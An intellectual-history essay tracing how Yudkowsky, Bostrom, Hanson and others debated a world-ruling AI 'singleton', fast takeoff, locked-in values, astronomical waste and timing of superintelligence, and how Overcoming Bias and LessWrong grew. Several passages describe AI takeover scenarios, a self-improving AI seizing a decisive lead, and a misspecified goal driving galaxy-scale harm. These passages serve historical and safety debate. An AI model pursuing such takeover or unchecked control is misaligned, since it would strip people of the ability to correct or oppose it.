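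A sysop, or system operator, administers a computer system and decides what its other users may do. Yudkowsky's Sysop was a Friendly AI that would do the same for the physical world. In September 2000 he told the list that he wanted to build a Sysop "instructed to be friendly while preserving individual rights", not one that would create the best of all possible worlds.

A Sysop would be a singleton on either of Bostrom's definitions, and its purpose was close to one Bostrom had suggested. On 22 November 1998 he wrote that a singleton might adopt any of a large number of goals, such as allowing humans and posthumans to pursue their own goals without coercion. In the same message he reported Yudkowsky's view that the world after the Singularity could take care of itself. Bostrom thought that human choices beforehand might decide which of several possible futures came about. By 2000 Yudkowsky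 was making detailed proposals about one of those futures.

The singleton therefore came first in writing, by about two years. Yudkowsky could have borrowed it, but the dates do not prove that he did, because the idea of a machine ruling the world was already familiar from fiction. Muehlhauser (2012), in his timeline of early ideas about AI risk, traced the idea of a likely convergence towards a singleton to D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966). In the novel the United States and the Soviet Union race to build superintelligent computers, and one of the machines improves itself enough to take control of the planet.

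Yudkowsky also disagreed with Bostrom about who could hold such power. Bostrom's list of possible singletons includes a democratic world government. Yudkowsky argued that an operating system for matter was too much power for any group of people, even everyone on the planet, because even benevolent people are not intelligent enough to use it well. He added that if the system were not superintelligent, somebody would write a superintelligence that could break into it and take over. On his view, a human world government could at most be temporary.

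Other members of the list also objected to the Sysop. Samantha Atkins argued that it would have to settle people's conflicts without ever having experienced what it is to be a person. Yudkowsky replied on 14 September 2000 that the discussion had convinced him he needed to write a web page specifically about Friendly AI. Another critic asked how far ahead the Sysop was supposed to predict the effects of its decisions, and how much of the available resources it would leave for everyone else. On 19 September, Matt Gingell responded to Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI whose purpose was to remain within "Friendly Space" however its design changed, saying that one would first have to give the notion of Friendly Space some grounding.

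In November Yudkowsky conceded that he had been "somewhat cavalier" about Friendly AI, mostly because he had assumed that morality was objective. He was now writing a document on the subject, and its April 2001 draft included a section on the Sysop scenario. Bostrom cited this draft in the last step of his evolutionary argument, where he gave a friendly superintelligence as an example of a singleton. Bostrom's concept was older than the Sysop, but by the time he published it he was using Yudkowsky's work to illustrate it.

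Bostrom's word also lasted better than Yudkowsky's. In May 2002 a critic on the Extropians list complained that "the Sysop Scenario" was jargon Yudkowsky had invented and nobody else used. Ten years later Muehlhauser, then SI's executive director, used "singleton" in his timeline.

### Why one AI mattered so much to SI

SI's interest in a singleton followed from its expectations about the speed of AI progress. If many machines become more capable at about the same rate, none can simply impose its goals on the rest, and people can correct a bad one with the help of the others. But if one machine improved itself from roughly human ability to vast superiority within days or weeks, it could use its lead to stop anyone else from catching up, and its goals would determine the future. The most important task would be to get those goals right before the machine started to improve itself, since there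 might be no second attempt.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, instead expected a Friendly AI to become more intelligent slowly while operating within a human economy. In October 2000 Yudkowsky wrote that he hoped to persuade Goertzel that a very rapid rise was more likely, or at least that it made sense to "overdesign" for one. To accept the second argument, one only has to think a rapid rise is possible. An AI that would remain safe after a sudden leap in ability should also be safe if its ability increases gradually.

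That is reasonable advice for someone designing a single machine, but less convincing as a strategy for the whole field. A slow rise of many AIs would create problems, such as arms races between their owners, that careful design of one machine cannot solve. Those problems need laws and treaties, which an organisation cannot work on if it puts all its effort into designing the first AI.

### Hanson's case for many powers

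Robin Hanson gave one of the best reasons for wanting a singleton. His model of space colonisation predicted that, without one, competing colonists would burn up the resources of the universe in a race to expand. Yet he did not think a single AI project was likely to take over the world.

On 17 September 1998 Hanson wrote that Yudkowsky seemed to be the only person on the Extropians list willing to defend "explosive growth", meaning sudden and very rapid growth of the world economy. He asked which other processes Yudkowsky would accept as relevant analogies and suggested several, including the evolution of the biosphere, the growth of cities and scientific progress. Many parties improve together in most of these processes, so accepting them as analogies would count against the idea that one party would leave all the others behind.

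Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question at length on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008, and MIRI later published the exchange as a book. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that planned to use its own tools to make still better tools. Eventually its costs would be so low that it could suddenly expand and "take over the world", in the sense of dominating most industries. He accepted that even a tiny chance of this might tempt an investor, but asked what could convince anyone that the company had even that chance. Yudkowsky answered that the company would have to be doing something on the scale of the invention of animal or human brains.

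Hanson's example reflected his general view of innovation. He held that progress comes mostly from many small improvements made in different places. A project that worked alone would miss most of them, while one that traded and shared with others would help its rivals grow. He therefore expected a competitive world with leaders only modestly ahead. Yudkowsky replied that a company's tools do not improve the brains of its staff, whereas an AI could rewrite the part of itself that does the thinking, then use the improved version to make the next improvement.

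Human history gives each of them some support. Humans left every other animal far behind, which suggests that a new kind of mind can outpace its competitors. But this took many thousands of years, and the advantage went to the whole species, with no single tribe ever gaining control of the rest. Yudkowsky's case depends on AI being different in both respects.

Even if Hanson was right, a singleton could form more slowly, for example by treaty. The company he imagined would also not be a singleton, because a firm that dominated most industries might still have to obey governments. But the evolutionary argument applies fully to the future Hanson expected, since it concerns what happens when many powers keep competing.

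### Locking in bad values

The most serious objection to a singleton is that it might have bad values and be impossible to remove. Bostrom (1997) described this danger in *Predictions from Philosophy?*, before he had published the term "singleton". He told a "somewhat ludicrous" story in which one of two religions arises, roughly by chance. Its followers use drugs and brain implants to keep believers and win converts until they dominate the Earth. They then begin to transform the universe into whatever they value most, perhaps giant centrifuges inscribed with trillions of prayers. He used the story to illustrate what he called tracks, courses of development that a civilisation is unlikely to leave once it has started on them.

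The 2005 note explains why a bad singleton would be worse than a bad state. A state that adopts a ruinous economic system may fall behind its competitors, some of its people may leave, and others may see that life is better elsewhere and demand reform. A singleton would face none of these pressures because there would be no society outside it. Bostrom added that surveillance and mind control might allow a singleton to prevent internal challenges for ever.

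He also noted that a good singleton could deliberately preserve different societies within it, and that its inhabitants or their representatives could decide its goals. A singleton therefore need not be oppressive, but these possibilities don't make a good one more likely than a bad one. The evolutionary argument makes the problem harder because it requires a singleton strong enough to prevent competition from ever restarting, and one that its people could easily overthrow might not be strong enough.

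One possible solution is to make only a few basic rules permanent and leave everything else open to change. Bostrom suggested that a superintelligent singleton might enforce certain background conditions, such as security, so subtly that people would hardly notice it in daily life. Yudkowsky's plan for a Sysop that protected individual rights was similar. But someone still has to choose the rules. One member of the Extropians list asked how Yudkowsky would define individual rights, whether the Sysop would overrule people for their own good, and what it would do when some of them rebelled. In December 2001 a defender of the Sysop wrote on the SL4 list that it was meant to create "the most perfect universe possible". Someone replied that it might be impossible to define such a universe in a way that everyone could accept.

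In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed that the first superintelligence should work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly, and should act where those wishes agree. Bostrom had suggested something partly similar on 7 December 1998, when he argued that a superintelligence could work out the moral system implicit in people's use of words like "good" and "right", even if nobody had ever written it down. Yudkowsky's proposal goes further because it is based on what people would want after they had improved.

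The plan needs a machine with the power of a singleton, since a weaker one could not act for humanity if a powerful government or a rival AI opposed it. The plan reduces the danger that programmers will permanently impose their own opinions on everyone. But they would still have to decide whose wishes to count and how to extrapolate them, and if they got this wrong, the machine might be too powerful for anyone to correct.

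## Astronomical waste and the turn from speed to safety

If nobody can correct the first superintelligence once it is running, its makers have good reason to wait until they understand it better. In 2003 Bostrom tried to measure what is lost by waiting. He concluded that the loss is enormous, but that people should accept it if the delay makes an existential disaster even slightly less likely.

### Potential lives lost per second

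In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) pointed out that stars are burning their fuel without benefiting anyone. An advanced civilisation could use that energy to support people living good lives, so every year before it spreads through space is a lost opportunity. To measure this loss, he estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He took it to contain about 10<sup>13</sup> stars.

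His more cautious estimate assumes biological people. If ten billion (10<sup>10</sup>) could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10<sup>23</sup> at once. If each lives about a century, a century of delay loses 10<sup>23</sup> potential lives. A century has about 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, so each second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

The other estimate assumes minds that run on computers. Bostrom cited a proposal for structures that could extract 10<sup>42</sup> operations per second from a single star, or 10<sup>55</sup> from the whole supercluster. A human brain performs perhaps 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, and he thought simulating its surroundings would take little more computation. The supercluster could therefore run 10<sup>38</sup> minds at a time, which amounts to 10<sup>38</sup> lives per century, or about 10<sup>29</sup> per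 second. He set aside a higher estimate, 10<sup>46</sup> lives per century, because it assumed that people could make productive use of all the energy now going to waste, which no known technology comes close to doing.

### Why safety outweighs speed

Given these numbers, avoiding extinction seems to matter more than hurrying. If faster technological progress brought the colonisation of the supercluster forward by one second, it would add some 10<sup>29</sup> lives, and few other good causes could compete. But a civilisation that destroys itself loses its whole future, while the delays that people can realistically cause last for years or decades, a tiny fraction of the billions of years that galaxies last.

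Bostrom wrote that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. He did not spell out the calculation, but it is short. Suppose that the usable era lasts T years, that every year of it is worth the same, and that humanity has a probability P of getting there. The expected value is then proportional to P × T. If people wait d years and thereby raise their chance of success by one percentage point, it becomes (P + 0.01) × (T − d). Waiting is better as long as

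d < 0.01T / (P + 0.01).

Since P + 0.01 cannot be more than 1, the limit is at least a hundredth of T. If T is a billion years, the limit is at least 10 million years, and it rises to nearly 20 million if humanity's chance of success is only one half.

Counting lives makes the same result look less strange. On the computational estimate, a billion years would contain 10<sup>45</sup> lives. A year's delay loses 10<sup>36</sup> of them, while an extra percentage point of safety gains 10<sup>43</sup>. A one-year delay is therefore worthwhile if it reduces the risk of disaster by more than about one in a billion. Bostrom gave maxipok a utilitarian justification by concluding that "priority number one, two, three and four" for utilitarians should be to reduce existential risk.

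The argument assumes that future lives would be worth living and that creating them makes the world better. It also assumes that a life's value does not depend on when it is lived or how many other lives there are, and that people should maximise expected value. Bostrom argued that the argument would still work if some of these assumptions were relaxed. Someone who valued noble character or beauty as well as happiness, or who gave somewhat less weight to the distant future, could still regard the waste as enormous.

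However, the comparison between delay and risk depends heavily on the discount rate. If each year counts for 1 per cent less than the year before, almost all the value lies in the next few centuries. If success was already likely, a gain of one percentage point in safety then justifies a delay of about a year, instead of 10 million years.

### If only existing people count

Bostrom also considered a "person-affecting" form of utilitarianism, which is concerned with people who exist now or will exist anyway. On this view, extinction is bad because it cuts actual lives short, and the absence of possible people is no loss.

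If nobody now alive will see space colonised, extinction would take about forty years of life from each of the world's six billion people. Bostrom compared this loss to the harm done by poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing extinction would then be very important but would not automatically take priority over everything else.

But he thought it would be overconfident to give less than a 1 per cent chance to breakthroughs that would let some people alive today survive until then. Those people might gain billions of years of life, so they too would have an astronomical amount to lose. Rapid progress would help them survive long enough to benefit. A person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to weigh the risk that people die of old age against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone, and has a reason for speed that the total utilitarian lacks.

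SI's early case for haste rested on the number of people who die each day. If a friendly superintelligence could cure disease and ageing, each day's delay in building it would mean deaths that it could have prevented. At a recent rate of about 170,000 deaths a day, a year's delay would mean 62 million deaths, or about 0.8 per cent of the world's population. Someone who counts only these deaths should still wait a year if waiting reduces the chance of killing everyone by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

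The number of daily deaths supports haste only if waiting would do little for safety. Yudkowsky argued for this premise separately in 1998 and 2001, claiming that delay only makes things worse. Bostrom's utilitarian argument weakened the case for haste by implying that even a tiny improvement in safety would justify a year's delay.

### Why Yudkowsky changed course

Yudkowsky described his change of mind in a series of autobiographical posts on Overcoming Bias. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he dated it to late 2002, when he looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and saw what they would really have done. He compared his old plan to building a gun, loading it and putting it to his own head.

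He had given up his earlier optimism in stages. At first he thought of the future as indestructible. Later he accepted that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, but he still believed that if people survived until the Singularity, it would be too intelligent to go wrong. By 2001 he accepted that somebody had to work on making AI friendly, but he did not really believe he could fail. In 2002 he concluded that even a well-meaning researcher with the best project in the world could kill everyone, because being more careful than rivals may not be enough.

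He decided to say, "I'm not ready." He thought this was hard for anyone in the field to admit, because researchers gained respect by writing code or promising to start once they had the money. He still intended to build an AI, but he now wanted to understand the problem first, even if others might be ahead.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected in the comments that making AI friendly would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI, so SI was unlikely to finish first. Yudkowsky answered that he had worked out a handful of basic problems, that other researchers wanted to go ahead without understanding even those, and that the problems looked like "automatic killers" to him. Legg replied that SI was still one small group attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer methods, and that if it did not finish first, its work was unlikely to affect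 humanity's future. His objection shows that, under its new policy of refusing to race, SI needed some other way to influence whoever built powerful AI first.

Yudkowsky wrote this account six years after the event, and he may have made the change sound more sudden than it was. A commenter quoted a message from 9 December 2002 in which Yudkowsky said he would welcome research into enhancing human intelligence, but that nobody would fund it, and meanwhile "Moore's Law goes on ticking", meaning that computers kept getting more powerful. He evidently still felt pressed for time. The commenter could not tell whether the message came before or after the realisation. Elsewhere Yudkowsky told readers to disregard most of what he had written up to 2001, and said he was unsure about 2002 and 2003.

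SI's own documents show only that its turn from speed to safety came between June 2001 and 2010. In 2000 its purpose was to bring about the Singularity, and in June 2001 it was still arguing against slowing down. By 2010 it existed to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Yudkowsky's date of late 2002 is consistent with these documents.

Yudkowsky wrote that "my insight into optimization", not Bostrom's work, let him see his mistake. He had come to think that good outcomes are a very small fraction of what a powerful AI might bring about, so a design nobody understands will almost certainly fail to produce one. *Utilitas* published Bostrom's paper about a year later, in November 2003. Yudkowsky could have seen a draft, but Bostrom's acknowledgements include Hanson and nobody from SI.

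Bostrom's earlier arguments for caution had not slowed Yudkowsky down. In 2001 Yudkowsky already accepted that the aim should be to minimise existential risk, but he favoured speed because he thought it was the safest policy. Bostrom's 2003 paper is about how much safety is worth, so it could not have shown Yudkowsky what he discovered about the danger of his own plan. On this evidence, SI's change of aim was mainly Yudkowsky's own work. Bostrom's argument gave the change a justification that outsiders could read in a philosophy journal.

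### From a moral argument to an appeal for money

Readers soon treated the paper as advice on charity. *Astronomical Waste* (Peter, 2007), a post on a stock-market speculator's blog, took it to show that under most reasonable ethical systems, unless they are selfish or parochial, philanthropy should go mainly towards preventing extinction. Bostrom had claimed less, since he drew his conclusion firmly for standard utilitarians and said that mixed ethical views might or might not lead to it.

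The phrase also changed its meaning. Bostrom's title referred to what is lost by delaying expansion into space, a loss he had argued was comparatively unimportant. According to the Effective Altruism Forum wiki's entry *Astronomical waste*, writers who use the phrase to support longtermism (the view that improving the distant future is a moral priority) usually mean what humanity would lose if it never expanded into space. Shulman, for example, wrote of the astronomical waste that would result if an asteroid wiped out humanity.

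Bostrom had written that "even the slightest effect" on the chance of eventual colonisation would outweigh any effect on its timing. This becomes an argument for donating to SI with one added premise, that a donation would raise that chance at least slightly. In a comment on Yudkowsky's 2008 post, Phil Goetz compared SI's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven is enough reason to be a Christian.

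Nick Tarleton replied that Pascal's wager fails for two reasons that do not apply to Friendly AI. He argued that a god who rewards Christians is not clearly much likelier than one who punishes them, and that anyone who accepts the wager is vulnerable to any idea that promises a large enough reward. Another reader, Tim Freeman, later argued that these objections did not solve the problem. As long as a reward can be infinite, he wrote, even the decision to eat an apple depends on remote guesses about what various gods want. He proposed a limit on how valuable any outcome can be.

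Shulman gave a more practical answer. Some extinction risks, such as asteroid impacts, are fairly easy to quantify, and donors know how to spend money to reduce them. If the risk from AI were low enough, donors should neglect it and fund work on those other risks instead. The size of the future was therefore no reason to prefer SI to an asteroid survey, because both would protect the same future. SI needed evidence that AI was a likely cause of disaster and that its own work would help.

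In a June 2010 blog post, the charity evaluator GiveWell (2010) made a similar distinction. It believed that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and regretted that many people laughed at the subject, but did not consider SI a strong opportunity for donors.

### Karnofsky's critique

Holden Karnofsky (2012), GiveWell's co-executive director, explained in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend SI. He posted the critique on LessWrong on 11 May. He thought existential risk was a promising area for philanthropy, but he objected to SI's plan and to SI as an organisation.

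Karnofsky first attacked the idea of designing a "Friendly" AI and then switching it on. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 per cent, even if SI produced a formal argument for the machine's safety and a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people checked it. The designers might have stated the wrong goals, stated the right ones incorrectly, or given the machine a flawed picture of the world, and he argued that complicated plans usually fail when people can't test them and correct mistakes. He admitted that he had no tight argument for the 90 per cent figure.

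Karnofsky's second objection was that SI ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, and the user decides whether to take it. An agent would work out the best action and carry it out. He argued that nearly all existing software could run as a tool, and that a very intelligent tool would be much safer than an agent and could help people design safe agents. He thought SI might be making a disaster more likely by encouraging researchers to think in terms of agents.

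If that was right, the size of the stakes did not help SI's case. A vast future magnifies the harm of a small increase in risk as much as the benefit of a small reduction, so donors who do not know which is more likely have no reason to give.

Karnofsky reported that a common argument for supporting SI was that "even an infinitesimal chance that it is right" would be enough. He rejected this argument, and wrote that prominent representatives of SI seemed to reject it too, because they believed that people should support SI only if it was a strong organisation with strong arguments. Karnofsky (2016) later recalled that most of the supporters he had met relied mainly on the argument from a tiny chance. For some time he had thought that he disagreed with them mainly over "Pascal's mugging", a puzzle in which a stranger demands a small payment and promises a reward so vast that paying seems worthwhile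 even though the promise is almost certainly false. His account suggests that SI's official case differed from the one that persuaded its donors, although it relies on a critic's memory of conversations.

### The replies

Muehlhauser, who had read a draft of the critique, generally agreed that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct, especially about SI's past competence as an organisation, or incorrect but not yet answered clearly in writing. Commenting on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he pointed to comprehensive changes at SI, including consolidated bank accounts that several people regularly checked. He said that when he became executive director and phoned SI's advisers, most told him that nobody from SI had ever asked for their advice.

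Other commenters disputed the distinction between tools and agents. One argued that an AI that only gives advice could still be dangerous if people carried out long, complicated plans without understanding them, and that a superhuman adviser would be most useful for such plans. A systems administrator said that when he automated his own work, he would write a program to answer a question, then let it act with as little human input as possible once it answered reliably. A third reply held that calling a design a "tool" makes it sound safe but doesn't make the mathematics behind it much easier to get right.

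These replies show that tools are not automatically safe, nor likely to remain tools, but they do not answer the objection that SI planned to risk the world on a theory it could not test. Karnofsky's proposal at least let people inspect a machine's advice before acting on it.

### Thorstad on the size of the future

More recent critics have questioned whether the stakes are astronomical. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), written at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, Thorstad accepted for the sake of argument that creating more happy people is good. But he argued that the usual calculations overstate, by many orders of magnitude, the value of reducing existential risk. The journal *Ethics* published a version of the paper as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024).

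His main target was Bostrom's 2013 claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million lives in expectation. But those future lives exist only if humanity survives for a billion years, or 10 million centuries. For humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century must be no more than about two in a million. Many longtermists estimate this century's risk at 15 to 20 per cent, roughly a hundred thousand times higher.

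Suppose instead that the risk stays at 20 per cent per century. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to last about five centuries in total, counting this one, which makes 5 billion lives at Bostrom's rate of a billion per century. Cutting this century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point then saves about 50 lives instead of 100 million. The 2003 paper's delay of 10 million years also assumes that a civilisation which avoids disaster now will last a billion years.

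Thorstad also criticised calculations that consider one danger in isolation. Preventing a plague does less good if something else is likely to kill everyone soon afterwards. He took a published model in which a $250 billion programme reduces the risk of biological extinction by 1 per cent of its original level. Under the highest of the model's three estimates of that risk, the programme costs between 12.5 cents and $5 for each year of life saved. If the total risk from all causes is 20 per cent per century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200. If, in addition, the programme reduces biological risk only in the present century, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000. Thorstad estimated that the best current health charities save a year of life for about $100.

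The third mistake is neglecting how populations change. In his 2013 example, Bostrom assumed that a billion people would live on Earth throughout, but under standard demographic models there is a significant chance that the population will fall well below that.

One reply is that existential risk is high now but will soon fall permanently to a very low level, which Thorstad calls the "Time of Perils Hypothesis". If so, surviving this century could secure an enormous future. People who share SI's expectations about AI have a particular reason to believe the hypothesis, because they think a friendly superintelligence, especially a singleton, could protect humanity from most other threats. But the astronomical value of reducing risk then depends on a controversial prediction about AI. Thorstad's models also cover only extinction, so they leave open how valuable it would be to prevent a permanent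 tyranny. And if the risk this century is close to 20 per cent, it deserves great attention for the sake of the people alive today.

### Bostrom on timing in 2026

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) examined what follows if only people alive today count. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI had called for a global ban on advanced AI in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replied that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies, since 170,000 people already die every day. In 1998, Bostrom had urged Yudkowsky, who was then in a hurry, to consider waiting.

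His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. Launching gives a longer expected life if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone. This is true for any x below about 97 per cent.

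But people can also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Let p be the initial chance of catastrophe, and suppose that it declines at a rate r. Let m<sub>0</sub> be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40) and m<sub>1</sub> the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). The launch time that maximises expected years of life is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m<sub>0</sub> + r) / (m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>)],

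or zero if this is negative. If the risk falls by 10 per cent of its current level each year, an initial risk of 50 per cent justifies waiting a little over nine years. An initial risk of 20 per cent justifies about eight months, and one of 5 per cent no wait at all.

The model probably exaggerates the harm of a short delay. It gives everyone a constant 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, which produces the right average lifespan but is about three times the actual death rate of 0.8 per cent. Most people alive today will not die for decades, so they lose less by waiting a few years than the model implies. In one of Bostrom's more complex models, though, even a dramatic fall in mortality lengthened the best pause only moderately. In that model, safety work progressed fastest just after the technology existed, and later years were given less weight.

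For this reason Bostrom summarized his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He meant that developers should move quickly until they have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, and then be ready to pause for months or a few years while they test it. He warned that a badly designed pause could drive the work underground or become a permanent ban, and said that his analysis did not by itself support any particular policy.

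A 97 per cent risk is hard to accept partly because the model counts only total years of life. Bostrom noted that one could also read the risk as the expected share of the population that dies. Under the model, certain death for 96 per cent of people would then be acceptable if the other 4 per cent gained 1,400 years each. Most people would call that monstrous, which suggests that total years of life are a poor guide when one decision imposes such losses on others.

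In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom described *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he found abhorrent in present circumstances. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom defended the person-affecting view as one part of a more plausible and complex ethics.

The new paper is consistent with the 2003 paper, in which Bostrom had already said that people who count only existing lives should care about speed. He had also planned to analyse the timing from the impersonal point of view, but he left that for future work, which he said "might never get done". If the 2003 assumptions hold, such an analysis could support a much longer wait, because ten years are only a hundred-millionth of a billion-year future.

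## The shared blog, book and conference, 2006–2009

Yudkowsky's 2008 explanation of why he had changed course appeared on Overcoming Bias, a blog that carried FHI's name. The blog opened on 20 November 2006, a year after FHI began work, and writers from Oxford and SI shared its readership. During the next two years, Bostrom co-edited a book that included two chapters by Yudkowsky, and Yudkowsky spoke at an FHI conference on the book's subject.

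### Overcoming Bias

Hanson says he started blogging at about the time he became a research associate of FHI. When he introduced the blog, Overcoming Bias, he described it as "brought to you by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University". Its subject was cognitive bias, the psychologists' term for systematic mistakes of judgement such as overconfidence and wishful thinking. Anyone could comment on most posts, but the editors chose who could write them, and prospective authors first had to send Hanson an essay.

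The subject suited FHI. Sandberg lists method, or how to think well about highly uncertain things, as one of three main interests that emerged in the institute's early years. An early version of the blog named 21 contributors, according to the *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*. Five of them worked at FHI or soon would: Bostrom, Sandberg, Rebecca Roache, Guy Kahane and Nicholas Shackel. The contributors also included Yudkowsky, Shulman and Hal Finney, another veteran of the Extropians list.

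FHI's staff wrote little of the blog, however. The LessWrong wiki page *Overcoming Bias* lists 48 posts from the first 25 days. Hanson wrote 24 of them, Finney nine and Yudkowsky five. The institute's own staff wrote five, about a tenth of the total, with two each from Bostrom and Kahane and one from Shackel.

The two groups responded to each other in these early posts. On 25 November Bostrom defined a bias as a non-rational factor that systematically pushes someone's beliefs in one direction. The next day Hanson suggested that it was more useful to think of bias as "cheaply avoidable error", and Yudkowsky proposed starting from the patterns of error that psychologists observe, because there are too many ways of being wrong for a definition to capture. In December several authors discussed disagreement. Shackel argued that two people might reasonably continue to disagree if they could not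 communicate some of their evidence, and the following June he organised an FHI conference on what probability theory implies about reaching agreement.

None of the 48 titles mentions AI or existential risk. The blog later became an outlet for SI's main subject, partly because SI lacked a good outlet of its own. In *Penguicon & Blook*, Yudkowsky set out his writing plans up to August 2008. He wanted to spend a month or two on long series about transhumanism. These would go on SI's blog, which he called "currently fairly defunct", or on Overcoming Bias if its readers wanted them. By the end of 2008 he had used Overcoming Bias to describe his change of mind and to debate Hanson on how suddenly AI might take off.

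Bostrom also used the blog for work he had not published elsewhere. On 1 January 2009 he proposed a "parliamentary model" for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. They should imagine the theories as parties in a parliament, give more seats to the theories they find more plausible, and let the parties bargain over what to do. He mentioned a paper in progress with his colleague Toby Ord, but as of 2018 it seems not to have appeared.

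### The founding of LessWrong

In *Whither OB?*, posted on 17 November 2008, Yudkowsky asked readers what should become of the blog. He said he had not finished but was far behind schedule and needed to move on soon. One reader called the blog the "Robin and Eliezer show" with occasional guests, and questioned whether it was worth remaking without the two of them. Several readers wanted a forum where anyone could contribute, while others expected such a forum to decline into mob rule.

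Yudkowsky chose to open a new site, with his old posts as its first content. The site, LessWrong, began in February 2009, although the EA Forum's wiki dates its founding to early March. Overcoming Bias then became Hanson's personal blog. LessWrong ran on software adapted from Reddit, which let users vote posts and comments up or down. Under the rules on its original About page, anyone who had earned 20 points from other users' votes could publish on the main site. Any established user could therefore spread one of Bostrom's concepts by applying it to something new, without the editorial approval that authors had needed on Overcoming Bias.

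### What FHI contributed

FHI's most visible contribution to both sites was its name. LessWrong's About page also said that FHI had brought the site to its readers, and both sites carried a disclaimer that neither FHI nor Oxford endorsed the views on them. Many readers still took Overcoming Bias for Oxford's own blog. A notice from its first week, *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), describes it as part of FHI. In March 2007 another blogger, in a post also called *Overcoming Bias* (2007), wrote that FHI was hosting it. A reader of the archives, nameandnature (2008), called it "the blog of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute" and named Yudkowsky as one of its main contributors. Readers who discovered Yudkowsky this way first knew him as a writer on an Oxford blog, although he had no post at Oxford.

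The evidence about money is less clear. The timeline describes LessWrong as sponsored by FHI, and Overcoming Bias as apparently supported by FHI at the beginning. But on Overcoming Bias' *About* page, the bloggers listed several organisations they were affiliated with as supporters and wrote that none of these had "paid us to blog". FHI may have covered some running costs, but a large subsidy is unlikely because it had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom at the time.

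A company called Trike Apps, not FHI, ran LessWrong, hosting and maintaining the site. According to the timeline, FHI's direct contributions to it were minimal, but FHI's researchers were influenced by what they read there. By 2011 LessWrong described itself as associated with both FHI and SI, in a passage reproduced in *Futurists blogging about thinking* (2011).

Even a loose association with Oxford could help SI, because the two blogs reached people it wanted as donors. When GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) gave a first opinion of SI, its author knew about the issue only from LessWrong, Overcoming Bias and conversations with SI's president, Michael Vassar.

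### Two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*

Before the blog existed, Yudkowsky was already writing two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection that Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković were editing for Oxford University Press. On 4 June 2006 he sent links to both drafts to SL4, the Extropians' chat list and several other mailing lists (Yudkowsky 2006, *Two draft papers*). He said he might not have much time for further editing, but could still correct any gross mistakes that readers found.

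The first chapter, "Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks", introduces findings from experimental psychology about errors that people reliably make. Yudkowsky applied these findings to global catastrophes and advised people to read this chapter before the one on AI. Bostrom's 2002 paper had already offered reasons why people neglect existential risks, and this chapter complements it with laboratory evidence.

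If people misjudge probabilities in simple experiments, their confidence that the world is safe deserves less trust. But a bias can also exaggerate a danger, for example when a disaster makes a vivid story, so the experiments cannot show how likely any particular catastrophe is. That requires a separate argument, which Yudkowsky gave for AI in his other chapter.

He circulated this second chapter as "Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk", and its final title was "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". He called it the "new standard introductory material on Friendly AI" and asked people who had linked to *Creating Friendly AI*, his book-length treatment of 2001, to link to the chapter instead. So he intended a chapter in Bostrom's book to replace SI's main text for newcomers. In the subject line of his message, he described it as a paper on "AI and existential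 risk", using Bostrom's term, although the titles of the chapter and the book used "global".

The chapter contains the line about an AI that need not hate people to have another use for their atoms. It also discusses what Yudkowsky called technical failure, in which a machine does not do what its designers expected. In his example, the designers train a neural network to recognise smiling human faces, then build an AI that tries to bring about whatever the network recognises. The network might respond the same way to a tiny picture of a smiley face. This mistake would be harmless in a weak machine, but a superintelligent one might cover the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Yudkowsky used the example to criticise a proposal by Bill Hibbard, who objected in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) that an AI able to control a galaxy could surely tell a smiley from a face.

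Yudkowsky's example works even if the machine can tell them apart, as long as its goal depends on the network's response and not on what the machine knows about human happiness. Bostrom had warned him in 1998 that intelligence does not guarantee good motives, but Yudkowsky rejected Bostrom's remedy at the time. By 2006 he was presenting a version of the same problem as a reason to fear AI, in a book that Bostrom was editing. He may not have taken the idea from Bostrom, since by his own account he learned the lesson from the flaws in his earlier designs.

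Oxford University Press published the book in September 2008. Yudkowsky had put the drafts on SI's website 27 months earlier, so people on the mailing lists could read and dispute the arguments before publication.

### The conference of 2008

FHI held a conference on global catastrophic risks in the same year, with workshops alongside it. Yudkowsky spoke at the conference, and AI was one of several topics. Bostrom and Rafaela Hillerbrand, a researcher at FHI, had already organised a smaller workshop on existential risk in the autumn of 2007. Sandberg considers the conference an important milestone in building an academic community around such risks, and counts the book among FHI's key early achievements. He is judging his own institute's work, but no earlier event in FHI's record brought the field together on this scale.

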